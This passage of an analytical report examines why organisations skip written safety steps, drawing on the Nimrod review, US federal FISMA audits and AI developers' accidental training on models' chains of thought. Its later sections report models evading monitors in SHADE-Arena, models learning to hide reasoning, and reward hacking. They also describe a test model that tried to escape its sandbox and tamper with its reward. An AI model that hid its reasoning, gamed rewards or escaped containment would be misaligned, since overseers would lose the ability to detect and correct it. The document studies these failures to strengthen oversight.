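But the case also supports careful documentation. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have exposed the fire risks and prevented the loss. He had the benefit of hindsight, but the people responsible could have found the leaks and the refuelling problem in the fleet's service history. He therefore recommended keeping safety cases but making them much shorter, writing them in-house with help from operators and maintainers, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Haddon-Cave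 (2009) announced in *Nimrod Review* that the MOD had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations on military aviation.

Other teams have had these faults too. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has listed problems that its inspectors commonly find, including safety cases that do not match the actual state of a plant, that reflect a "good news culture", and that people assume are sound once someone has signed each individual document. The list does not show how many safety cases have these faults, and inspectors tend to remember the bad ones.

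### Too many safety steps

Managers can usually add a safety step more easily than they can remove one. They can introduce a new form the same week as an accident, but to abolish one they have to argue that the site will be no less safe without it, and they may be blamed if anything goes wrong. Rae and colleagues (2018) call the resulting build-up safety clutter. According to a position paper from RMIT, an Australian university, they define it as procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make operational work safer. myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* reports that in every organisation Rae and colleagues studied, managers could add activities without evidence that they would help.

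Some clutter is duplication, in which two activities do the same job. Other clutter comes from generalisation, as when a manager applies a precaution designed for one dangerous task to every task. The Safety of Work, a podcast on which Drew Rae discussed the study, mentions a work site where staff had to create a hazard for a manager. *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) helps explain why such activities survive. It argues that safety work is primarily a performance and that preventing injuries is only part of its purpose. A form that prevents no injuries may still reassure a client or a head office.

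Clutter could lead people to skip important steps because it takes up time and because staff learn that they can usually leave a step out without consequences. They may then leave out the one step that matters. Haddon-Cave similarly criticised military safety cases for giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. However, researchers have explained how clutter accumulates better than they have measured its harm. To measure the harm, they would have to compare how often staff complete a vital check when it is one of ten and when it is one of a hundred.

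If clutter is the main reason people skip safety steps, a longer procedure will lead them to skip more. Shortening it is hard, because attempts to simplify often replace several specific rules with a general one that covers too much.

### When is it right to skip a step?

Some departures from a procedure are improvements, because nobody can write a procedure that foresees every situation. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, argue that people constantly adjust their work to changing conditions, and that these adjustments produce both success and failure. They call the traditional approach of finding and removing what goes wrong "Safety-I", and want organisations to combine it with "Safety-II", the study of what goes right. Meyer and Rowan had similarly observed that informal arrangements between committed staff often keep the work running smoothly in decoupled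 organisations.

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, rejects the contrast, writing that Hollnagel's Safety-I has little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done in at least 70 years. Her objection matters here because the case for trusting local judgment looks stronger if the only alternative is blind obedience to a rulebook. A rule can also come from an engineering analysis of a danger that the person doing the work has never seen.

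Local judgment works best when people know what a step is for and will soon find out if skipping it does harm. The aerospace programmers who split up large classes could see at once whether the code had become easier to work with, but they could less easily see the harm to their manager's planning.

An engineer building a training environment for an AI model may find that the reward function keeps missing attempts to cheat. Letting it read the model's chain of thought catches more of them, so the engineer sees only an improvement. If the model learns to leave its plans to cheat out of its reasoning, another team's monitor stops raising alarms, perhaps months later, and that team may well conclude that the model is behaving well. A sentence explaining the purpose of the rule against this might have been enough to keep the engineer from removing a safeguard without seeing what it protected.

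Experience is an especially poor guide to whether a backup check is needed. A check that catches a serious fault once in 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of finding nothing in 100 uses, so it looks unnecessary to the person who carries it out. Someone who wants to drop such a check should ask whoever knows why it exists and record the decision. Even this doesn't guarantee a safe decision. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's engineers knew what the O-rings were for, recorded their decisions and had them reviewed.

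### Which causes can a better document cure?

The Nimrod case involved most of the common causes of skipped steps, but not pure technical error. The clearest example of such an error so far is the fault that exposed chains of thought to Anthropic's reward code.

| Cause | Example | Could a better document cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | QinetiQ never clarified its role as independent adviser | Yes, by stating what the adviser must read and check before signing |
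| Ignorance | Very few people at the Nimrod's base knew that the safety case existed | Largely, if it is short, easy to find and written with its users |
| No named owner | The MOD's many committees made it hard to tell who was responsible for what | Yes, if the person it names has the time and authority to act |
| Pressure | Managers put budgets ahead of airworthiness | No, because they already knew that safety was supposed to come first |
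| Technical error | Reward code received text that it should not have seen | No, because staff can believe that they are following the rule |
| Ceremony | QinetiQ approved reports that nobody there had read | No, because people can sign a longer form without reading it too |

Better documents can partly address other causes. A document can narrow the gap between how work is imagined and how it is done if the people who do the work help write it. It can slow drift if it preserves the original limit, and it can reduce clutter by being shorter.

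Investigators can also easily mistake one cause for another. Staff who skip a step to meet a deadline may say the rule was unclear because that feels safer than saying their manager rushed them. If the organisation accepts this answer, it will rewrite the rule, and staff will skip the new version the next time a deadline is close. AI developers racing to release a model face the same kind of pressure.

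## What do audits of government information systems show?

US federal agencies have had to put their information security rules in writing since 2002, and independent auditors check every year how well the agencies follow them. One level on the auditors' scale means, in effect, that rules are written but not consistently followed. In fiscal year 2025, auditors rated the National Archives, the Office of Personnel Management and the Small Business Administration at that level.

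### How a FISMA evaluation works

FISMA, the law behind these rules and checks, covers all of an agency's information systems, including those contractors run for it. The agency's inspector general does the yearly evaluation or hires an outside auditor to do it. The evaluation questions come from a council of inspectors general and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes the questions.

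The 2025 edition, CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), calls these questions metrics. Auditors had to answer 20 "core" metrics, which they assess every year, and five new supplemental ones. Each measures how fully the agency carries out a practice, such as keeping an accurate inventory of its hardware. The metrics fall into ten domains, such as security training and incident response, and the domains fall into six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The auditor rates each metric at one of five maturity levels.

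| Maturity level | Is there a written rule? | Do staff follow it consistently? | Does the agency measure whether it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ad Hoc | No | There is no formal rule to follow | No |
| 2. Defined | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Consistently Implemented | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. Managed and Measurable | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it makes changes as a result |
| 5. Optimized | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it keeps updating the rule as threats change |

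Level 2 is officially defined as having policies that are "formalized and documented but not consistently implemented". OMB normally considers a program effective only at Level 4 or above, so excellent documents alone are not normally enough for an effective rating.

One of the new metrics concerns responsibility for security. An agency reaches Level 2 by deciding who is responsible and telling its staff. For Level 3, people's security duties must appear in their job descriptions and performance plans. Level 4 requires adequate resources and data on how well the arrangement works. Level 5 is the first to include leaders holding staff accountable and enforcing the requirements.

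Auditors average the metrics to rate each domain, each function and the whole program, but inspectors general keep some discretion. Small differences in the average can decide a rating. In an example from the guidance, an inspector general rates an imaginary agency's Identify function effective, with an average of 3.6 on the core metrics, and its Recover function not effective, with an average of 3.4. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) inspector general's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) rates OPM at Level 2 overall, with an average of 2.49, and its Govern function at Level 3, with an average of 2.50.

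Auditors can't test everything. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) had 49 systems in the scope of its audit, and the accounting firm Sikich examined six of them, according to NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2025). Sikich and the inspector general chose the six together, not at random. Sikich also scanned for vulnerabilities and tried to break in. OPM's auditors also used their judgment to pick samples, and they warn that the results are unlikely to represent the agency as a whole. If three of six sampled systems break a rule, that doesn't mean half of the agency's systems do. Some tests use data on every system or account, though, and these give better estimates of how often staff miss a step.

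### What auditors found in fiscal 2025

FedScoop's *Auditors find problems with SBA's information security program* reports that the Small Business Administration (SBA) fell below the effective level in nine of the ten domains and earned the top rating in the other, incident response. SBA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)* concludes that the agency had defined policies but had not consistently implemented them, which matches the definition of Level 2.

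At the National Archives, three functions were at Level 2 and three at Level 3. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) failed for the sixth year in a row, according to HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services’ Compliance*, which covered systems from five of its divisions. NASA also fell short of the effective level, but for a different reason. NASA OIG's *Evaluation of NASA’s Information Security Program* (2025) found that the agency carried out its policies consistently but lacked measures of whether they worked.

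| Agency | Overall level | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| SBA | 2 | Six domains at Level 2, three at Level 3, one at Level 5 |
| National Archives | 2 | Seven domains at Level 2, three at Level 3 |
| OPM | 2 | Five domains at Level 2, five at Level 3 |
| HHS | 3 on core metrics, 1 on supplemental metrics | No function reached Level 4 on either set |
| NASA | 3 | Policies followed, results not measured |

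A rating of "not effective" is therefore a poor measure of whether an agency has written procedures that it doesn't follow. All five agencies fell short of the effective level, but only three were at Level 2 overall. In those three, auditors placed 18 of 30 domains at Level 2, 11 at Level 3 and one at Level 5. These agencies are not a random sample. EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency, for example, reached Level 4 on 19 of the 25 metrics.

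Even a Level 2 rating for a whole domain does not always mean that staff are ignoring a rule, because the rating can average low scores where no rule exists with high scores where staff follow the rule well. The National Archives got Level 2 for governance although it had written no guidance on "cybersecurity profiles", which describe an agency's current and intended security. Its managers said the profiles had not been a priority because NIST had finalised the relevant framework only the year before. OPM was still at Level 1 on the same metric. HHS's Level 1 rating on the supplemental metrics may also be partly because those metrics were new.

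Staff at an agency rated Level 3 can still miss steps. The SBA rose to Level 3 overall in fiscal 2026, but its auditors found serious lapses in a sample of five systems. One system was supposed to have a security assessment every year but went without one from March 2022 until 30 June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA OIG Finds Cyber Risk Tracking Gaps*. Another system's permission to operate expired in January 2025, and the agency did not extend it for more than 14 months.

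### A rule about idle accounts

The National Archives audit shows how a clear rule can fail. Unused accounts are a security risk because an intruder who takes one over may go unnoticed. The 31 December 2024 version of the agency's written procedure therefore says that "all accounts will be disabled after 60 days and de-provisioned after 90 days". It also says that the inspector general's office gets an email once an account has been idle for 30 days, and that the agency deletes accounts that have been de-provisioned for more than 180 days.

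This is a good rule to audit because it gives a number of days, applies to every user, and can be checked against the login dates the system stores. Sikich found that 406 of 3,890 user accounts were still enabled after being idle for more than 90 days. It also found that 20 people who had left the agency between October 2024 and March 2025 still had working accounts.

The agency explained that its operations staff did not fully understand the many scripts (small automatic programs) that manage the accounts. The procedure was clear, and the agency had disabled some idle accounts as required, but a script then switched them back on. Staff who checked only the record of disabled accounts might have believed that they were complying.

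Sikich found the fault by checking the state of the accounts themselves. A better-written procedure would not have stopped the script, though a document explaining what each script did might have helped someone find the fault.

The 406 accounts are about 10% of the total, but the rule applies only to idle accounts. The audit does not report how many idle accounts the agency had disabled correctly, so the rule's failure rate is unknown. The count also excludes any accounts that had been idle for 60 to 90 days, which already broke the first half of the rule.

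Auditors had reported this weakness before, and eight earlier recommendations on managing access were still open, so Sikich made no new recommendation about the accounts. The agency had started the year with 28 open recommendations from its 2023 and 2024 audits and closed eight of them.

### How often do agencies miss a step?

Maturity levels don't measure how often staff missed a step, but some of the individual findings do. The largest set comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where the accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen (CLA) examined 24 systems at 11 facilities and in the department's cloud. VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) contains CLA's 19 recommendations. VA policy requires staff to test each year whether they could restore a system after a disaster, but staff had not completed that year's test for 43% of systems.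 And 45% of high-impact systems, whose failure would do the most harm, had not had the full exercise they needed.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must fix critical vulnerabilities within 30 days, but an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax found older ones in six of seven sampled systems (ExecutiveGov, *TIGTA Rates IRS Cybersecurity Not Effective for FY 2026*). Reviews covering many agencies found similar gaps in meeting two other requirements. One is a binding order on cloud security from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) (ExecutiveGov, *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements*). The other is a requirement to list devices such as sensors and building controls (MeriTalk, *GAO: Most Agencies Fall Short on Cyber Requirements for Networked Devices*).

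| Written rule | Who had to follow it | How many fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Test recovery plans every year | VA, fiscal 2025 | 43% of systems |
| Meet the basic standard for security logs | OPM, fiscal 2025 | 19 of 55 systems (35%) |
| Fix critical vulnerabilities within 30 days | IRS, fiscal 2026 | 6 of 7 sampled systems (86%) |
| Adopt secure cloud settings by 20 June 2025 | Federal civilian agencies | 88 of 102 agencies (86%) |
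| Set up, maintain and report a list of networked devices | Large civilian agencies, September 2026 | 15 of 22 agencies (68%) |

Treating these figures as typical would exaggerate the problem, because audit reports concentrate on failures. Agencies follow some rules much more closely. By March 2026, 93% of IRS systems met the requirement for phishing-resistant login. In a year, the number of IRS systems with sensitive data that were not sending logs to the central monitoring tool fell from 53 of 389 to 16 of 413. The audit figures also combine partial and complete failures. An agency that secured most but not all of its cloud services by the deadline may be counted as a failure alongside one that did nothing.

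The cloud order also had earlier deadlines, and agencies did worse as the work became harder. Forty of the 102 missed the February deadline for sending CISA a complete list of their cloud services. By late April, 53 had not installed the required checking tools everywhere they should have. Eighty-eight missed the 20 June deadline for changing the settings themselves. Part of the increase may be due to delays at one stage holding up the next, but it also fits the simpler explanation that agencies find it easier to report on a system than to change it.

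Agencies can complete a step and later let it lapse. Fifteen agencies had set up a device list, but only 11 of them were maintaining it. A reviewer who checks only whether a list exists may mistake an unmaintained one for compliance.

### Why agencies fall behind their own rules

Some of the causes are the same as in software teams and the Nimrod case. The SBA's procedure for reviewing outside suppliers did not specify what evidence to collect or how to record the review, so reviewers left some reviews incomplete, a problem that a better document could fix.

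Written procedures could do less about the SBA's other main problem. The agency had planned to track its security risks with a central software system, but officials cancelled the system without a replacement. Staff kept tracking the risks by hand, which contributed to the late assessments that auditors found in 2026. The SBA now plans to use software that sends automatic reminders before permissions expire. OPM had a similar setback when it cancelled its software registry project before it finished writing the procedures for its software inventory.

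Veterans Affairs has policies for most of what its auditors examined. But it is large and decentralised, and many of its systems are so old that their makers no longer support them. CLA found that no single person or office was accountable for controlling access. Computer staff may have to work with several other offices to remove an employee's access to a system, and the auditors found many accounts that had stayed open after their owners left.

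Staff shortages can also undo earlier progress. NASCUS's *2024 Audit of the CFPB’s Information Security Program* reports the inspector general's finding that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had an effective program in 2024. Two years later, *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says* (Bracken, 2026) reported that the bureau was understaffed and had not implemented security measures consistently. The bureau's chief information officer objected that the new audit lacked context and overlooked "significant improvements".

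Agencies can often miss a deadline without much consequence. CISA issued its cloud order as a binding directive, but *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that the inspector general concluded CISA has no power under existing law to compel agencies to comply. The inspector general therefore made no recommendations. CISA had held more than 80 information sessions, given 17 agencies hands-on help and sent alerts to those that were late, so ignorance of the order can't explain much of the failure to comply.

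### The government-wide count

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has repeatedly counted how many of 23 large civilian agencies have effective information security programs. HS Today's *Cybersecurity Guidance for Inspectors General Needs Updating, GAO Says* puts the share at between 22% and 30% from 2017 to 2020, or five to seven agencies. GAO reports seven for fiscal 2020, FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’* reports five for fiscal 2021, and GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) reports eight for fiscal 2022. The count therefore stayed between five and eight over six years, and the rise to eight in fiscal 2022 is too small to establish a trend.

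CIGIE's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024), from the council of inspectors general, found that about 60% of agencies had effective programs, with little change over the four years. That is a better result than GAO's, from a count that runs a year later. It includes many agencies outside GAO's 23, and those must have done considerably better for the total to reach 60%. Part of the reason may be that small agencies have fewer systems to track. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the Peace Corps, with a budget of about $410 million, was still at Level 2 in fiscal 2026, as MeriTalk's *Peace Corps IG Finds Cyber Weaknesses in 9 of 10 Security Domains* reports.

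Both counts divide agencies only into effective and not effective, so they don't measure how many agencies had rules they did not follow. Agencies at Level 1 and Level 3 fall into the same group. In its review of fiscal 2020, GAO criticised this split as too imprecise and found that unclear guidance led inspectors general to apply the ratings inconsistently.

The counts can't show whether FISMA improved security either, because every agency has to comply with it, which leaves no comparison group. GAO asked officials at 24 large agencies, including the Department of Defense. Officials at 14 agencies said that FISMA had improved their programs to a great extent, and those at the other ten said to a moderate extent. These officials ran the programs, so they had some reason to report improvement, but they also knew what had changed. If they are right, written requirements and yearly audits can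 help a good deal and still leave most large agencies below the effective level.

### Does a good rating mean good security?

Critics have long called FISMA a paperwork exercise, in which agencies are rated well for having security plans and certificates while their networks remain vulnerable to attack. OMB has since partly moved towards this view. In its 2025 guidance, it describes a "shift in emphasis away from compliance" and encourages inspectors general to consider the practical effect of a weak safeguard, not just whether one exists.

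The present scale addresses part of the criticism, since an agency with only documents can score no higher than Level 2. But an agency needs data on its own performance to reach Level 4, and collecting data can become a formality too. Agencies and inspectors general told GAO that some metrics do not accurately evaluate security programs. They wanted the metrics to better account for risk, staffing and agency size.

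The IRS scores show that a governance rating alone can give a much too favourable picture of an agency's defences. In fiscal 2026, the IRS averaged 4.0 on the core metrics for Govern, which covers strategy, policy and the assignment of responsibility. It averaged 2.6 on those for Protect, which includes access and the secure configuration of computers. Six of the seven sampled systems had overdue critical vulnerabilities that year.

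Low ratings can also coincide with real security weaknesses. At the National Archives, Sikich's testers used weak and reused passwords to get into accounts with administrator access, then created new accounts with control over the agency's network. This break-in is much stronger evidence of danger than a missing signature. But it does not independently confirm the rating, because the auditors used its results in their assessment.

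Testing whether ratings predict breaches would take some care. An agency with good monitoring notices intrusions that a badly run one misses, so better agencies may report more incidents. Attackers also choose targets for their information, which has little to do with how well an agency follows its rules. Inspectors general are supposed to consider recent incidents when they set a rating, so a link between ratings and incidents in the same year would be partly circular. A fairer test would compare ratings with later breaches at agencies of similar size, or with the results of break-in attempts by testers who had not seen the ratings.

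Some attacks would get past an agency that followed its rules perfectly. In the SolarWinds attack, which became public in 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network management program, and several agencies received them. Installing updates promptly is normally good practice, but here it let the attackers in. A high rating for keeping software up to date would have been little evidence of safety from this attack, because the weakness was in the design of the safeguard, not in how staff carried it out.

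### Veterans Affairs disputes its audit

The VA rejected all 19 of CLA's recommendations. Its main objection, quoted in FedScoop's *VA fails watchdog FISMA audit on IT security, but agency disagrees*, was that the audit "captured a snapshot in time", while the department manages security continuously. It said it was already doing much of what the auditors recommended and had cut the number of repair plans more than a year old by 93%.

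The objection has some merit. CLA finished its work in October 2025, but the inspector general didn't publish the report until July 2026, when the findings were about nine months old. CLA acknowledges that a scan on a particular day can't show how long a vulnerability has been on the network. The VA might have fixed a flaw the morning after the scan found it.

This objection is weaker against the specific findings. CLA replied that some of the tools the VA cited were not in use during the year under review. Some of the vulnerabilities CLA found had long been public, and attackers were known to have exploited some of them elsewhere. The recovery test figures cover a whole year, so they are not snapshots.

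The same kinds of problem also recur. Of the 23 recommendations from the previous year, 17 remained open in some form. MeriTalk's *Audit Faults VA FISMA Compliance, but Agency Disagrees* notes that CLA had already found "an overall inconsistent implementation of the security program" in 2019. Similar findings over six years are hard to attribute to the timing of any one audit.

The VA also said that federal standards do not require an independent check of every safeguard before a system goes into use. CLA agreed that the department could concentrate on the most important safeguards, but it objected that people who worked on the systems were assessing them, and that the independent team had the resources to examine only a small portion of the systems due for review. CLA had seen no evidence that the team was concentrating on the most important systems.

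### What carries over to an AI developer?

Nobody can infer from audit percentages such as the VA's 43% how often an AI developer skips a safety evaluation. A federal agency may run hundreds of systems, some of them decades old, and may need years to buy replacements. The companies that train advanced AI models are younger, write much of their own software and employ many people who could find a faulty script. They also have commercial deadlines, unlike the National Archives.

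The audits suggest that writing a rule down does not ensure that people follow it. Agencies have a legal duty to follow their rules, detailed standards to work from, and an independent auditor who checks them every year and usually publishes the results. Many still miss steps that they have clearly described. An AI developer that points to a policy but has no comparable audit gives outsiders less reason for confidence than an agency at Level 2, because an auditor has at least checked what the agency does.

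Outsiders also have reason to be careful with a developer's assessment of itself. GAO compared agencies' risk ratings for 53 of their technology projects with its own assessment of the agencies' records. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Better IT Dashboard Investment Risk Ratings* reports that the two agreed on 27 projects, while GAO saw more risk than the agency did in 24 and less in two. The ratings differed partly because some were out of date, so the agencies were not necessarily hiding anything. The projects were not AI systems, but people who run AI projects have similar reasons for optimism.

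The technical failures are the closest match to the error that let Anthropic's reward code read chains of thought. In both that case and the case of the National Archives script that switched accounts back on, software broke a rule that staff could believe they were following. An auditor needs to examine what the system did in such cases, which is one argument for replacing written security descriptions with automated checks.

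Auditors of an AI developer would also need a complete list of what to examine. The VA had assigned about 95% of its network to a known system, but many of the devices in the remaining 5% were servers with significant or critical functions. If a developer has hundreds of training environments, the one that breaks the rule could likewise be missing from the list.

AI developers' rules are often harder to audit than federal ones. An auditor can clearly determine whether an organization followed a rule like "disable the account after 60 days" or "the reward function must not read the chain of thought". But "test the model adequately for dangerous capabilities" requires the auditor to judge what is adequate, and AI safety has no settled equivalent of NIST's catalogue of safeguards or the 25 FISMA metrics. Two auditors could therefore give the same developer very different ratings.

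A yearly audit would also come too late for some AI safety steps. If a developer finds three months after a training run that the reward function took the model's reasoning as input, correcting the code protects only models trained later. By contrast, if the National Archives disables an idle account three months late, it still prevents any later misuse of that account.

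## What happened when AI developers broke their own training rules?

At least three times, Anthropic has trained models in ways that let the reward depend on their reasoning. The first time, with Claude Opus 4, it had no strict rule against doing so. By the time it trained Claude Opus 4.6, staff were trying to keep the reasoning from affecting the reward, but two technical errors allowed it to. One of those errors also affected several other models, including Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI has since found a similar fault in its past training runs.

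### Claude Opus 4 and the missing rule

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was low partly because Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. This argument is weaker if training has taught the model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its chain of thought, so it mattered whether the reward had depended on what the model wrote there.

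METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed drafts of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that the model had never lost reward for writing about deception, cheating or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible.

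In the final report, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. Anthropic had no strict policy against this kind of training pressure, and only METR's questions revealed some internal miscommunications about it. The company had moved away from the practice in the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 so that it could rely somewhat more on their reasoning in later assessments.

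The company had not adopted a rule for staff to break, so the Opus 4 case is poor evidence about whether people follow written safety steps. It is better evidence that the steps should be written down, because even a one-line policy would have given engineers something to check their reward functions against, and might have exposed the confusion before an outsider did.

The case also shows that a company's first answer can be unreliable, although METR reported nothing to suggest that Anthropic meant to mislead. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed one interview by the time it published and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but an honest employee could also have been mistaken.

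METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was very low, largely because the model's abilities were limited. But it objected that a model under this kind of pressure might learn not to mention misaligned goals, in which case their absence from its reasoning would be weak evidence that it had none.

### Two errors in Claude Opus 4.6

On 5 December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the report published with the model, describing its tests and safeguards) to clarify that it had "continued our practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". Outsiders could learn from this what the company meant to do, but it was not an instruction to the engineers who build training environments.

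The first report of a breach came two months later, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6. According to the card, the company had again tried to avoid directly influencing the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, but a technical error made the reward depend on that reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). These episodes occurred disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

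The share was tiny, but it included reasoning that is especially important for safety monitoring. When someone asks for a report that could help them do harm, a model may use its reasoning to consider whether to help. A grader with access to that reasoning could have rewarded it for merely sounding responsible.

The second error was far larger and exposed chains of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. Anthropic disclosed in its April 2026 risk report that the affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. In some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which score answers by how good a person would probably find them.

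In a training run of 10 million episodes, the first error would have affected fewer than 1,000 episodes and the second about 800,000.

The larger error also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic published the 8% figure for Mythos Preview only, so it can't be assumed to apply to the other two models. The February system card for Opus 4.6 disclosed only one of the two errors in that model's training.

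This gap also affected Anthropic's attempt in February to explain a change in how Opus 4.6 reasoned. The change appeared in SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task and asks it to complete both without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, while Opus 4.6 mentioned it only 26% of the time. Opus 4.6 also evaded the monitor more often than earlier models when the monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic suggested two possible causes. It had started the model's training with reasoning written by earlier Claude models, and Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote text resembling its reasoning in answers to users. The explanation left out a third possible cause, the larger error.

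On SHADE-Arena runs with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected about 3.8% of the time, up from roughly zero for previous models. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic thought it plausible that the error had affected such abilities, but did not know by how much. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, which could explain the change on its own.

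### The leak in later models

The exposure continued after the April report. Commenters on Redwood Research's article about the incidents pointed out that the error had also affected Claude Opus 4.7, in 7.8% of episodes, and Claude Opus 4.8, to a much smaller extent. A summary on the investment site Webull gives 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a figure that Anthropic described in its August 2026 risk report as a lower bound.

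| Model | Share of episodes exposed | Further detail |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (smaller error) | Under 0.01% | Mostly late in training, on reports related to misuse |
| Mythos Preview | About 8% | Computer use, office work and some technical problems |
| Opus 4.7 | 7.8% | Same error as in Mythos Preview |
| Opus 4.8 | Much lower than in Opus 4.7 | Readers cited the model's system card |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% | New controls aim for less than 0.1% |

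These figures show that finding the error was not enough to bring the exposure to zero. They do not prove that Anthropic left a known fault in place, because a company can find an error after it has finished most of a model's training and then release that model months later.

Even the new target of 0.1% would allow a share of episodes more than ten times as large as the smaller error in Opus 4.6, which Redwood Research thought could plausibly have affected the model's behaviour. Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on which episodes are affected, and an average over all of training doesn't show which ones they are.

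### How Anthropic repaired its training environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, describes what went wrong. Since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to cheat on its tasks went unnoticed until late in training, the company had been building tools to spot bad habits learned in training. The tools grew from a handful of automatic classifiers into a review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026, staff were producing environments faster than the company could vet them, and a person had to decide what to do about each one the tools flagged.

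Staff also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on chains of thought. They traced this to several misconfigurations in the software behind the production environments, and found other problems there that had built up in messy code over the years. Even engineers who knew the rule could therefore have broken it without noticing.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the software. Rewards and environments now had to follow an agreed specification, and engineers added technical measures to make accidental training on the model's reasoning less likely. Each environment's owners used the pause to test and repair it. The company also rebuilt its review process so that every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could be used in another training run.

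Anthropic's remedy therefore included a document specifying how a reward must be built. Software can compare such a specification with the code, which it can't do with a general policy. Anthropic did not try to solve the problem by reminding engineers of the rule, and an environment without a certificate could not go back into training.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repair. The faults included scoring that a model could cheat, broken tasks and misconfigurations. The figure suggests that earlier screening had missed a substantial number of faulty environments, but it does not measure how many environments leaked reasoning. It is also not directly comparable with the 8% for Mythos Preview, which counts episodes rather than environments, because a model may attempt one environment's tasks far more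 often than another's.

The new process also has faults. Some flawed environments never set off a warning. In other cases, human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic has responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning and working with environment owners to make the warnings more precise. Both changes are sensible, because reviewers who see many false alarms tend to expect the next one to be false too.

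Before the freeze, Anthropic had shown that it would undo bad training when it noticed the problem. In February, it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff went back to a version from before these habits appeared and changed the training environments. The habits were visible in what the model wrote, but people are much less likely to notice reasoning that a model has learned to leave out.

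To test the effects of flawed training environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones where its models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its isolated test environment, attacked other simulated systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. None of the released models that Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations behaved as badly.

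Anthropic believes its work on the environments in spring is a major reason for the difference. The experiment makes it plausible that bad environments can cause serious misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence about the freeze, because the researchers chose all 80 environments for their flaws, while a production run mixes flawed environments with many sound ones. It also tested the effect of environments that reward cheating, not of showing the model's reasoning to the reward code. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to the security incidents during tests of its models, which it reported in July.

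### How OpenAI found its own error

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI found its error by building an automatic detector for training on chains of thought and running it over past training runs. The detector showed that some grading models had been able to read the reasoning of models in training. In training one of these models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had used an affected grader in 1.5% of attempts.

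OpenAI then investigated whether this had made the reasoning less useful to monitors. It concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely, and offered two main kinds of evidence. Staff at Redwood Research reviewed a draft and mostly agreed.

The first concerned the scores. OpenAI compared a grader that could see the reasoning with one that could not. The two agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different instructions. So the reasoning had no large effect on the scores, but the comparison could miss a small one. In Redwood's example, if two graders without the reasoning already disagree 3% of the time, the comparison cannot rule out that access to the reasoning changes another 1% of scores.

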